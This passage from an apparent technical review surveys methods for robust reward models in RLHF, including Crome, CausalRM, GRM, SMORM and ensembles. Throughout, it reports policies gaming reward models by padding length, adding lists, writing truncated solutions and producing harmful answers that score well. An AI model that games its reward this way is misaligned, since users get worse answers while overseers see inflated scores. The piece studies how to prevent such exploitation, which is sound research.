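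Crome's headline gains come from models that are given both answers together. Reinforcement learning usually needs a model that scores each answer separately, and for those models the average gain over RRM was only 2 points. On hard chat questions, Crome was 3.3 points worse than RRM. With two smaller base models, Crome's average gain over RRM ranged from 1.1 to 5.5 points.

The evidence on surface features is stronger. reWordBench changes the wording or layout of RewardBench's examples, for instance by adding quotation marks, typos or irrelevant code comments, while trying to preserve their meaning. Among the models that read both answers, Crome scored 72.7% on this benchmark, RRM 64.7% and the standard model 60.0%. But the usual accuracy check, on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, would have ranked Crome slightly below the standard model, at 74.0% against 74.6%.

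To test best-of-n sampling, the researchers drew answers from a 9-billion-parameter policy and asked GPT-4 to compare the ones that different reward models selected. At n = 4, Crome's choice beat the standard model's in 28.1% of comparisons and lost in 13.9%. At n = 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. The gap widens only because ties become rarer. Excluding ties, Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons at every n. A reward model that resisted overoptimisation better should win a larger share of these as n grows, and the results show no sign of that. However, even n = 32 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 2.5 nats, a quarter of what Gao and colleagues reached with best-of-n.

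The safety results show that Crome's advantage grows with the number of samples, but that Crome remains exploitable. On WildGuardTest, which includes prompts that try to elicit harmful answers, selecting the highest-ranked of two samples gave a harmful answer about 32% of the time with every reward model. With 32 samples, the figure was 42.1% for the standard model, 41.7% for RRM and 39.4% for Crome, so Crome slowed the increase but did not prevent it. The paper did not test Crome in reinforcement learning, which can move a policy much further than selecting among samples does.

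### What the rewritten answers can teach

Crome relies on the language model to identify the right attributes and to change only those. The global warming example raises doubts about both. Its list of causal attributes includes format, which is one of the features that reward models most often overvalue. Format belongs on the list here because the user asked for a table. But if Gemini also listed it for a question where layout makes no difference, Crome would train the reward model to prefer formatting that doesn't improve the answer.

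An edit meant to change one attribute can also change another. To reduce clarity, Gemini deleted the explanation that greenhouse gases trap heat, which also made the answer less complete. This edit still passed the check. The preferred answer also wrongly states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, when it usually reflects more, and the edits for format and conciseness kept this mistake. An automatic editor can teach a reward model about accuracy only to the extent that the editor can detect errors.

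Replacing Gemini with Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reduced Crome's advantage over RRM from 5.3 to 2.6 points on RewardBench and from 8.0 to 3.2 points on reWordBench. Losing at least half the advantage suggests that the language model's ability matters a good deal. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining advantage as a sign that the method does more than transfer the language model's knowledge, and they may be right. However, neither of the reward models they compared with Crome had access to Gemini's rewrites, so it is hard to separate the benefit of Crome's design from that of extra data written by a capable model.

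Even perfect edits would not be enough on their own. Suppose the score is aC + bS, where C is a causal feature and S is a spurious one. For two answers to the same question, the difference in score is

Δ = a · (difference in C) + b · (difference in S)

If an edit changes C but not S, the second part is zero, so the pair can teach the reward model a suitable value for a but provides no information about b. The original preference pairs remain in the training data and can still make b positive.

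The paper's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that training finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which sets b to zero when nothing else determines it. Under that assumption, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious features, so their number hardly matters. The theorem also assumes that changing a causal feature never changes a spurious one. That fails for length, because adding an explanation makes an answer longer. The researchers acknowledge that some spurious features change along with causal ones, and add the ties to deal with this.

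The ties do help. In the ablations, Crome did worst without any, and ties based on unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. But they leave a loophole. Consider a reward model that computes

relevance × (correctness + length)

On an unrelated question, relevance is zero, so both answers score zero and the tie loss is as low as possible. On the original question, length affects the score as much as before. The paper similarly describes the model as learning to reward bullet points only when the content is relevant. The reWordBench results suggest that the effect usually extends to relevant answers, although the tie labels don't require it.

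### Splitting the representation in two

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid naming features altogether. Their method, CausalRM, adds several small components to an ordinary reward model:

- **Two latent parts.** An encoder like InfoRM's turns the backbone's representation h into a "causal" part with 128 dimensions and a "non-causal" part with 512. Each part has its own KL term.
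- **A reward head.** This computes the score from the causal part alone.
- **An adversary.** This is a second head that tries to predict preferences from the non-causal part.
- **A decoder.** This tries to reconstruct h from both parts together, so that the encoder can't simply throw information away.

The adversary works through gradient reversal. Normally, training adjusts both a head and the layers beneath it to reduce the head's error. Here, training adjusts the adversary as usual but flips the sign of the adjustment for the layers beneath. As the adversary gets better at predicting the preference from the non-causal part, the encoder changes to remove the information the adversary uses.

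Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on mathematics and open-ended dialogue with 7-billion-parameter models. They compared it with InfoRM and with GoalRM, which trains the representation to distinguish outputs that reach a goal from those that don't. In the table, "pairs" means accuracy on preference pairs from datasets not used in training, and "policy" means the share of mathematical problems the policy solved after reinforcement learning.

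| Reward model | Pairs, mathematics | Pairs, dialogue | Policy, training datasets | Policy, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.0% | 59.7% | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 60.7% | 72.5% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 59.8% | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 62.3% | 74.0% | 89.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the policy solved 66.9% of problems from the training datasets and 80.0% of those from other datasets. Training with CausalRM raised these figures by 7.1 and 9.6 points, slightly more than training with GoalRM did. Training with InfoRM made the policy much worse. The policy learned to write truncated solutions without the required final answer, and InfoRM kept scoring them highly. Accuracy on pairs did not predict this failure, since InfoRM's was slightly higher than GoalRM's on the mathematical datasets not used in training.

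On the dialogue task, the language model Qwen3-Max compared the policies' answers. On prompts from the training distribution, CausalRM's policy won 54.8% of comparisons with the standard model's policy and lost 12.1%. Against GoalRM's policy, it won 42.3% and lost 16.1%. Two other judge models also preferred CausalRM's policy on average.

To test for length bias, the researchers grouped preferred mathematical answers by length and measured how much the average score varied between groups. Because these answers are correct, a good reward model's scores should hardly vary with length. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, compared with 0.12 for ODIN and 0.09 for the penalty of Wang and colleagues, although both of those methods explicitly target length.

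The sycophancy test again used a fixed phrase. Yang and colleagues put "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in training. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for the standard reward model and by 1.7 points for CausalRM. Like the earlier phrase, this one has little to do with endorsing false beliefs.

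In the most informative test, the researchers changed only the final answer to mathematical problems and kept the working the same. When they replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the standard model. When they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, its score rose in 86.6% of cases, compared with 63.7%. The second edit makes the answer contradict the working, so a reward model that rewarded only consistency would have lowered its score, and CausalRM therefore seems to respond more to correctness than the standard model does.

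### What makes length end up in the unused part?

These results are good, but the explanation offered for them has a gap. The adversary removes information from the non-causal part if it helps to predict preferences, and length often does. The adversary should therefore push length out of the non-causal part. Since the decoder needs length to reconstruct h, training should then favour storing it in the causal part, where the reward head can use it.

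Only the KL penalty on the causal part works against this, and it is very weak. In the earlier bottleneck example, a dimension that separated long outputs from short ones added 0.82 to K for each output. CausalRM multiplies K by 0.001, so this dimension would add about 0.0016 to the loss for a pair of outputs. A feature that matches the label 80% of the time can lower the pairwise loss by up to 0.19, more than 100 times as much.

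A small example shows that CausalRM can meet its main objectives and still reward length. Let c be an answer's correctness and l its length, and suppose they are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Suppose also that judges prefer answers with a higher c + l. The encoder could then store

causal part: c + l

non-causal part: c − l

The reward head has the information needed to predict preferences. The adversary can learn nothing, because c − l is independent of c + l under these assumptions. The decoder can recover both correctness and length, since adding the two parts gives 2c and subtracting them gives 2l. But length contributes as much to the score as correctness does, so a policy can raise its score by padding its responses.

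CausalRM separates features that predict preferences from features that don't. Length ends up in the non-causal part only to the extent that it doesn't help predict preferences. The separation is also incomplete, because the adversary is a single linear layer and can't detect information that takes a nonlinear calculation to extract.

This makes the result with the added phrase surprising. If the researchers added the phrase to each answer independently, then whenever only one answer in a training pair had it, that answer was preferred 94% of the time. By the argument above, the reward model should have learned to use the phrase.

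In ablations on the altered test pairs from the training distribution, the standard model scored 59.2%, CausalRM without the split scored 66.8%, and full CausalRM scored 70.6%. CausalRM without the split is essentially InfoRM, so the bottleneck alone accounts for two thirds of the improvement. Removing both KL terms from full CausalRM lowered its accuracy to 46.0%.

The adversary also seems to matter, since accuracy fell to 67.3% without it. This may be because the reversed gradient also reaches the backbone, which both parts share, and weakens the features that are easiest to read there, such as a fixed opening phrase. Researchers could check this guess by trying to predict the phrase, or the length, from each part separately. If it is right, CausalRM may protect less well against subtle spurious features, and it could also weaken causal features that are easy to read.

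### Why preference data alone can't identify the causes

The difficulty is not limited to CausalRM. *ODIN* cites a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues that learning separate underlying factors without supervision is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. Preference labels provide supervision, but only for the total score. In the example above, a model that stores c and l separately would predict the labels exactly as well as one that stores c + l and c − l, and more data of the same kind would not change that.

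Statisticians call this an identifiability problem: different explanations imply the same data, so the data can't show which is right. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part can be identified, up to a reversible relabelling, if three conditions hold:

- The data come from several environments, which differ enough in their spurious features but share the same link between causal features and reward.
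- The learned causal part has the same distribution in every environment.
- The true causal features contain exactly the information needed to predict the reward, and the learned part contains enough to predict it too.

Suppose one website's answers are padded and another's are brief, while correct answers are equally common and equally valued on both. A representation that includes length would have a different distribution on each site, so the second condition would rule it out. However, CausalRM's training loss never compares environments, so it does not enforce that condition. The theorem describes a method that could work, but the experiments did not use it.

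The condition can also exclude features that do cause quality. If one website had more correct answers than the other, a representation with the same distribution on both sites would have to leave out correctness. So someone still has to know which differences between environments are spurious.

Researchers could get information that ordinary preference data lack by showing judges the same answer with and without padding and asking which they prefer. If the judges were indifferent, any preference for longer answers in the original data would probably come from something that accompanies length, such as detail. Crome approximates this experiment but assigns the labels itself instead of asking judges.

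If judges prefer an answer because it is padded, length is a cause of their preference, and a method that looks for the causes of labels is right to keep length as a feature. The labels would be the same whether the judges found longer answers more useful or mistook length for effort. A developer who wants to reward length only in the first case needs something other than the labels to tell the two cases apart.

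## Does it help to take features from pretraining or from human teaching?

A reward model can get features from pretraining or from people, as well as from preference labels. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text on almost every subject before it becomes a reward model. People can teach a feature directly instead of leaving the network to infer it from their choices.

### How a new head distorts old features

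A reward model's new head starts with random weights, and training usually adjusts the head and the pretrained backbone together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed that training both together can damage good features.

Suppose an answer's true reward is a + s, where a is its accuracy and s is its safety, and pretraining has already produced a feature equal to a + s. The score is this feature multiplied by a head weight v. Every answer in the training data has s = 0. If training adjusts only v, it sets v to 1, and the score is then also correct for answers where s is not 0.

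If training adjusts the feature as well, starting from v = 0, it increases both v and the feature's response to accuracy until their product fits the data. With squared error and very small steps, it stops at v = 0.79 and a feature of 1.27a + s. The score is then

0.79 × (1.27a + s) = a + 0.79s

This fits the training data perfectly but undervalues safety by about a fifth. Starting from v = 2 gives a + 1.82s, which overvalues safety. Training changes the feature's response to accuracy but not its response to safety, because safety never varies in the data. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

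If the head started at v = 1, training would change nothing, which suggests training the head first with the backbone frozen, then training both. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten image-classification tasks. Compared with training only the head, training both at once raised average accuracy on familiar images from 83% to 85% but lowered it on unfamiliar ones from 66% to 59%. The two-step method beat training both at once by about 1 point on familiar images and 10 points on unfamiliar ones. Freezing the features helped only when they were good and the new images differed a lot from the training images.

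### Keeping the language-model head

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, try to prevent distortion while still training the backbone. Their Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) keeps the layer that predicts the next word and adds the reward head beside it, so both heads use the same representation h. The loss is

(1 − α) · pairwise loss + α · text loss

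text loss = −log σ(β log π_LM(y_w | x))

Here π_LM(y_w | x) is the probability that the language-model head gives to the preferred answer. By default, α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. The language-model head can predict the answer well only if h keeps the information needed to write it, which limits how far training can distort the pretrained features.

The researchers derive the text loss from a contest between the reward model and an opposing policy. The reward model should fit the labels while leaving the policy as little to gain as possible:

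minimise over r: pairwise loss + γ · max over π of [average r − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

The best opposing policy is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, π* ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Adding a constant to every score would change the second term without changing π*, so the derivation sets the average score of the preferred answers to zero. The maximum then measures how far the opposing policy can get ahead of those answers, after paying the KL penalty. Substituting π* and dropping a constant turns it into

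−β · average of log π*(y_w | x)

Minimising this makes the preferred answers more likely under π*, which is what a language model's ordinary training on good examples does.

The argument is weaker at its last step, where GRM replaces π* with the language-model head because computing π* requires a sum over all possible answers. In the derivation, the reward determines π* completely. The language-model head shares h with the reward head but has its own weights, so a GRM could predict the preferred answers well and still give its highest score to a bad one. The derivation motivates the text loss but doesn't guarantee that it prevents this. GRM also never trains on attacks from an actual opponent.

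### What GRM improves

Yang and colleagues compared GRM with a standard reward model and with one whose backbone stayed frozen, all built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained the models on Unified-Feedback and tested them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness on unfamiliar prompts from HHH-Alignment.

| Training pairs | Test set | Frozen backbone | Standard | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
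| 8,000 | Unified-Feedback | 62.2% | 66.1% | 69.0% |
| 8,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.9% | 68.8% | 71.5% |
| 40,000 | HHH-Alignment | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | Unified-Feedback | 63.8% | 72.1% | 73.2% |
| 400,000 | HHH-Alignment | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

With 400,000 pairs, GRM gained 6.4 points on HHH-Alignment but only 1.1 on familiar data, as one would expect if it preserved features that generalise. With 40,000 or more pairs, the frozen model did worst of the models compared, and training it on fifty times as much data barely improved it. Pretrained features therefore need some adaptation before they can predict preferences well.

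The direct evidence of distortion is weaker. With 8,000 pairs, the frozen model beat the standard one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment, but the two scored about the same on MT-Bench, the other unfamiliar test set (67.6% and 67.7%). GRM may help partly by preventing overfitting, as InfoRM and BNRM seem to. In experiments by Duan and colleagues with 40,000 pairs, those two methods also scored higher than GRM on HHH-Alignment, at about 84%.

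To test proxies under optimisation, Yang and colleagues trained them on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the gold rewards of some other methods levelled off or fell once the KL divergence passed 4, while GRM's kept rising. With 7-billion-parameter proxies, GRM reached an average gold reward of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the standard model. The difference was clearer in PPO without a KL penalty, where the other methods' gold rewards began to fall early in training as their proxy rewards rose, while both rewards rose with GRM. GRM also still performed well when the researchers flipped 25% of the labels.

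The 7-billion-parameter result is harder to interpret because the gold model and those proxies all came from Mistral-7B-Instruct. A proxy that stays close to its pretrained features might agree with the gold model because they share a starting point, rather than because it has learned more about the preferences. The smaller proxies came from Gemma, so a shared starting point doesn't explain their improvement.

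### Less favourable tests of GRM

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, compared GRM with their own method. When the prompts used for optimisation came from a different dataset than the reward model's training data, the 2-billion-parameter GRM's gold reward rose during PPO but fell in best-of-n as the number of samples grew. When the prompts came from the same dataset, its gold reward rose quickly and then declined in PPO, while in best-of-n it rose slowly and levelled off. With 7-billion-parameter reward models and prompts from a different dataset, neither GRM nor the standard model showed clear exploitation. *GRAM* (2025), which proposes a generative reward model, reports that gold rewards fell early in PPO for its baselines, which included text-loss regularisation like GRM's.

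Zhang and colleagues also found GRM sensitive to the weight on its text loss. With weights from 0.01 to 10, its accuracy on RewardBench ranged from about 45% to 65% and was always below the standard model's. Most of that range is a poor test of GRM, because Yang and colleagues had already found that a weight of 0.1 was too high. The result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss because it conflicts with the original paper, which reported 66.8% for GRM and 64.5% for the standard model at that weight.

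The text loss doesn't seem to remove a preference for style. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer, three public GRM models scored between 44.0% and 48.6%, slightly worse than guessing, compared with between 82% and 90% on the easy part. A model that predicts text has to represent length and formatting, so the text loss helps to keep those features in h, and the reward head can still use them.

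### Features that track where an answer is heading

Another way to shape the representation is to make it predict how an answer will turn out. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (Nath, Slack and colleagues, 2024) borrows this idea from reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn how likely each action is to lead to a chosen goal.

During training, their method picks two points in a preferred answer and makes the representation at the earlier point more similar to the one at the later point. It also picks a point in the preferred answer and one in the rejected answer, and makes those two less similar. The added loss is

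−log σ(cos(h_i, h_j)) − log(1 − σ(cos(h_m, h_n)))

where h_i and h_j are the two points in the preferred answer, h_m and h_n are the contrasting pair, and cos is cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1. After training, the similarity between a half-finished answer and the average preferred answer estimates whether it is on course. In one example, a solution to a word problem multiplied the price of a dozen doughnuts by the number in a dozen, and the estimate dropped at that step.

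In mathematics, the method improved AUROC by about 0.05 and 0.09 on two familiar benchmarks and by 0.04 on average on unfamiliar ones. AUROC measures how well the reward model's scores separate correct from incorrect solutions, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data rose from 68.2% to 70.5%. When Nath and colleagues used the reward models in PPO, the policy trained with their method solved 1.7% more problems on average than one trained with a standard reward model.

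In the later CausalRM experiments, the method, tested as GoalRM, improved the policy more than a standard reward model did but less than CausalRM did.

The goal is learned from the same labels as the rest of the reward model. In the mathematical data, the preferred solution is the correct one, so the representation learns to track progress towards a correct answer. If judges preferred padded answers, it would learn to track progress towards padding. Nath and colleagues also point out that an unfinished answer can score highly if it seems likely to end well. A policy could exploit this by stopping early, though GoalRM's success in the CausalRM experiments suggests that policies rarely did so there.

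### What else pretrained features bring

A pretrained backbone also has biases that nobody chose. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preferences, but the Gemma-based one gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variants of "Freedom".

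Reward models built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, while those built on Llama favoured words about individual achievement. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions that had not been trained to follow instructions.

They then trained their own reward models from both backbones with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In further runs, offsetting the difference between Gemma and Llama took roughly 100,000 or more preference pairs. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

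The gap was also large in public GRM models trained on more than 630,000 pairs. This fits GRM's design, since a text loss that preserves useful pretrained features would preserve unwanted ones too. Christian and colleagues did not train matching models with and without the text loss, so their results don't show how much of the gap it caused.

The reward model's preference for "Freedom" did not come from the judges, but it affects the score, so a policy can earn reward by producing text that fits it. A KL penalty gives little protection if the reference policy comes from the same family as the reward model, because that policy already has the same preference. However, these tests use single words, and the preference is not itself reward exploitation.

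### Teaching a robot one feature at a time

Robotics researchers have tried to get features directly from people. A robot carrying a cup of coffee might need to keep the cup upright and stay away from the owner's laptop. If its representation has no feature for the distance to the laptop, no weighting of its other features will produce the right reward.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give a formal account of this problem. Let φ_H be the features a person uses to judge a task and φ_R the robot's features for the same situation. The misalignment between them is

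min over F of Σ ‖F · φ_R − φ_H‖² + λ · (number of dimensions in φ_R)

where F is a linear map and the sum runs over possible situations. The first term is small if weighted sums of the robot's features can reproduce the person's. The second discourages extra features, which the robot could mistake for relevant ones. Requiring F to be linear keeps the translation simple enough to learn from a little human feedback.

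Suppose a person cares about the distance to the laptop, d, and the tilt of the cup, t. A robot that stores only d can't recover t. One that stores d, t and the colour of the wall can recover both, but the extra dimension counts against it. One that stores d + t and d − t counts as perfectly aligned, because d and t can be calculated from them. So an aligned representation makes the right reward easy to learn, but the robot still has to learn the weights.

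In practice, nobody can write down φ_H, so the robot has to learn it from people. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, propose teaching the representation first and the task afterwards. Asking people to rate a feature numerically in many situations is slow, and their ratings are imprecise. A "feature trace" is easier to give. To teach closeness to the laptop, a person guides the robot's arm from just above the laptop to somewhere far away. Each position along the way should have a higher feature value than every later one, so a trace with 10 positions provides 45 comparisons for training a small network to compute the feature. Once the robot has the features it needs, demonstrations or corrections can teach it how much each one matters.

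Bobu and colleagues compared rewards learned from such features with rewards learned directly from the robot's raw observations. The taught features reduced the alignment error to a third, but when the features were noisy, the error was about the same as with raw observations. The benefit depends on teaching each feature accurately, and a policy could still exploit a taught feature in situations that its traces didn't cover.

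### Similarity judgements and camera images

A person can also teach a representation without naming any features, by judging which of two behaviours is more like a third. Bobu and colleagues describe a comparison in which representations trained with human supervision were usually better aligned than raw observations or representations learned without supervision. The human-supervised ones did poorly when people provided too little supervision to cover the relevant features.

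Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, extend this approach to robots that see through cameras. Their method, Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), starts with a pretrained vision network. A person ranks three videos from best to worst, and RAPL treats the second as more similar to the best than the third is. It then adjusts the network to make these judgements likely under a version of the Bradley–Terry model:

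P(video j is closer to i than k is) = σ(d(i, k) − d(i, j))

Here d is the distance between two videos in the network's representation. If j is at distance 1 from i and k is at distance 3, the probability is 0.88. After this training, the robot earns more reward the more closely its behaviour matches a preferred video in the new representation.

In one experiment, a robot arm often picked up a bag of crisps by squeezing the middle, although the user wanted it to hold the edges. RAPL corrected this and also worked for picking up a cup and for putting a fork in a bowl. The researchers built a reward from 20 human rankings and used it to generate many more rankings automatically. They report needing a fifth as much human preference data, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took them about a day.

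RAPL uses human feedback more efficiently, but its similarity judgements come from preference rankings. If the robot held the bag by its edges only in brightly lit videos, it would be impossible to tell from the rankings whether the user cared about the grip or the light. A feature trace can distinguish the two, because the person chooses what to vary.

### Noticing that a feature is missing

Teaching features one at a time requires knowing which are missing, as Tien and colleagues did when they added the "scratched" input. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot could detect a missing feature from a person's corrections.

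Suppose someone pushes the robot's arm away from a laptop. The robot works out how the push changed each of its features, then finds the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. People don't usually push harder than they need to. If a much smaller push would have had the same effect on the robot's features, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot's confidence that its features explain the correction is

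β̂ = k / (2λ (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is the actual push, u* is the smallest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions in which the arm can act, and λ is the cost of human effort. Take k = 7, λ = 1 and ‖u‖² = 5. If the robot has a feature for the distance to the laptop, ‖u*‖² might be 4.5 and its confidence 7. Without that feature, ‖u*‖² might be only 0.5 and its confidence about 0.8. When confidence is low, the robot barely changes its weights, which keeps it from blaming the wrong feature.

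Low confidence can also mean that the robot has the feature but learned it badly. For example, if a vase always stood on the laptop in training, a feature meant to measure distance to the laptop could have learned to measure distance to the vase. Lourenço and colleagues use the corrections to work out which object the feature should depend on, then generate training examples with that object in new positions. They ask the person to teach a new feature only if none of the existing ones fits. They tested this on a simulated seven-jointed arm.

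Bobu and Peng warn about "feature confusion", in which a representation lacks the feature behind a person's feedback but its other features can still explain that feedback. This would be a serious problem for a language reward model because some combination of the thousands of dimensions in h will fit almost any preference. Confidence could therefore stay high even when the reward model's explanation is wrong.

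### Human ratings as taught features

The closest equivalent for language models is to have people rate several attributes of each answer. Zhang and colleagues do this in their method, SMORM. One head learns from preference pairs in the usual way, while a second learns to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Both heads train the same backbone, so the ratings shape the features the first head uses.

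In the test with unfamiliar prompts and 2-billion-parameter reward models, SMORM's gold reward rose steadily in both PPO and best-of-n. The researchers used ratings only for answers already in the preference data, so the improvement came from the ratings rather than from extra text. In a separate test with 40,000 preference pairs, GPT-4o preferred SMORM's policy in 69.5% of comparisons and GRM's in 30.1%.

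SMORM's second head also scored the policies' answers on each attribute. Optimising against the standard reward model raised complexity and verbosity but lowered helpfulness, correctness and coherence, whereas optimising against SMORM raised all five. This evaluation is partly circular because SMORM scored policies that had been optimised against it, although the separate gold model also gave those policies higher scores.

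Collecting such ratings is expensive. HelpSteer2, the human-rated dataset in these experiments, has about 20,000 rated answers, and its creators needed several layers of checks to keep the ratings reliable. Ratings from a language model are cheaper, but it's unclear how much lower their quality is. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, reward models trained only on ratings scored 55.8% on RewardBench with the human data and 50.6% with 240,000 AI-rated answers. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone, they scored 66.0% with the human data and 76.3% with the AI-rated data.

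Five attributes are also very few for a general assistant. A robot that carries coffee may need only a handful of features, but an assistant may write both legal summaries and jokes, and the qualities that make each good have little in common. Even a well-taught feature needs the right weight. One version of SMORM scores an answer by the unweighted average of its five ratings, so a policy can raise its reward by being more verbose.

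## What do adversarial training and groups of reward models add?

A policy can exploit an error in one reward model that other reward models don't share. Developers can therefore train a group of reward models, called an ensemble, and lower the reward for outputs on which its members disagree. Adversarial training instead searches for outputs that a reward model overrates and trains the model to score them lower. Neither approach requires anyone to name the spurious features in advance. But both need evidence that a score is too high, and comparing reward models doesn't provide it when they all make the same mistake.

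### Three ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning several scores into one reward. The simplest is the mean. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest score, and variance-penalised scoring uses

mean − λ · variance

where λ sets how heavily disagreement counts. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question, and λ = 0.5:

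| Answer | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Gibberish that fools one model | 6.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Padded answer that fools all three | 3.8, 4.0, 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.99 |

The mean ranks the gibberish above the sound answer because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The other two methods rank the sound answer above the gibberish, but all three put the padded answer first.

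Worst-case scoring has no parameters to tune, but a single reward model that underrates a good answer can cause it to be rejected. The variance penalty is less severe, but its effect depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

The scores also need a common zero point. The Bradley–Terry model determines only the score differences between answers to the same prompt, so one reward model could score every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do. Its score would then always be the lowest, and the other models would have no influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small multiple of (r_w + r_l)² to the pairwise loss, which pulls the two scores in each pair towards opposite sides of zero.

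Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. Each ensemble had five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in random seed, which changed the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models improved the final gold reward by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no overoptimisation, but mean scoring did when labels were flipped.

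Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced it but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01, which did not noticeably reduce gold reward. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation took a penalty 20 times as large, and the policy improved much less.

### Why the members agree on mistakes

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes. Each run used a different random seed, which also changed the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

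Within each group of 25 reward models, accuracy on held-out data had a standard deviation of only 0.3 to 1.2 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. The preference data did not determine how the models should score unusual outputs, and the pretraining run affected those scores.

The researchers compared ensembles of five that shared a pretraining run with ensembles of five that did not. They used best-of-n to choose summaries, and a larger reward model compared these with the starting policy's summaries. With the largest reward models and mean scoring, the win rates were:

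| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Ensemble with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| Ensemble with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

In reinforcement learning, the larger model's score often fell while the training reward rose. This happened most often with single reward models, and in many cases with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. When the members were pretrained separately, it happened only with the smallest reward models.

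A standard formula helps to explain the difference. Suppose each reward model's error has variance s², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the error in the mean of k scores is

s² · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

With five models, 84% of the variance remains when ρ = 0.8 and 36% when ρ = 0.2. Adding more models can't reduce the fraction below ρ. Reward models fine-tuned from the same backbone start with the same features, so they tend to extrapolate to unfamiliar outputs in the same way, which makes ρ high. Pretraining the backbones separately gives the models somewhat different features, which lowers ρ.

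Pretraining the members separately doesn't bring ρ to zero, because they still learn from the same preference labels and from similar text. Eisenstein and colleagues found several exploits that every member of a separately pretrained ensemble rewarded. When they trained a policy to be helpful, the share of its answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the source. When they rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

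Disagreement between reward models is a poor warning of reward exploitation here. The paper cites earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, suppose five reward models give length a weight of between 0.18 and 0.22. If a policy adds 20 units of length, the five scores rise by between 3.6 and 4.4. These increases differ by at most 0.8, but even the smallest is 3.6, so worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score, still rewards the padding.

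Pretraining five language models is also far too expensive for most developers. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper designs in which several heads share one backbone or each member has its own small set of added weights (LoRA). It cites a comparison in which the LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than the shared-backbone ones. We would expect this if diversity matters, since heads on a single backbone all use the same representation.

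### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five needs about five times the memory and computation of one reward model whenever it scores an output. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this cost by averaging the networks themselves. They fine-tune M reward models from the same pretrained language model and average each weight across them:

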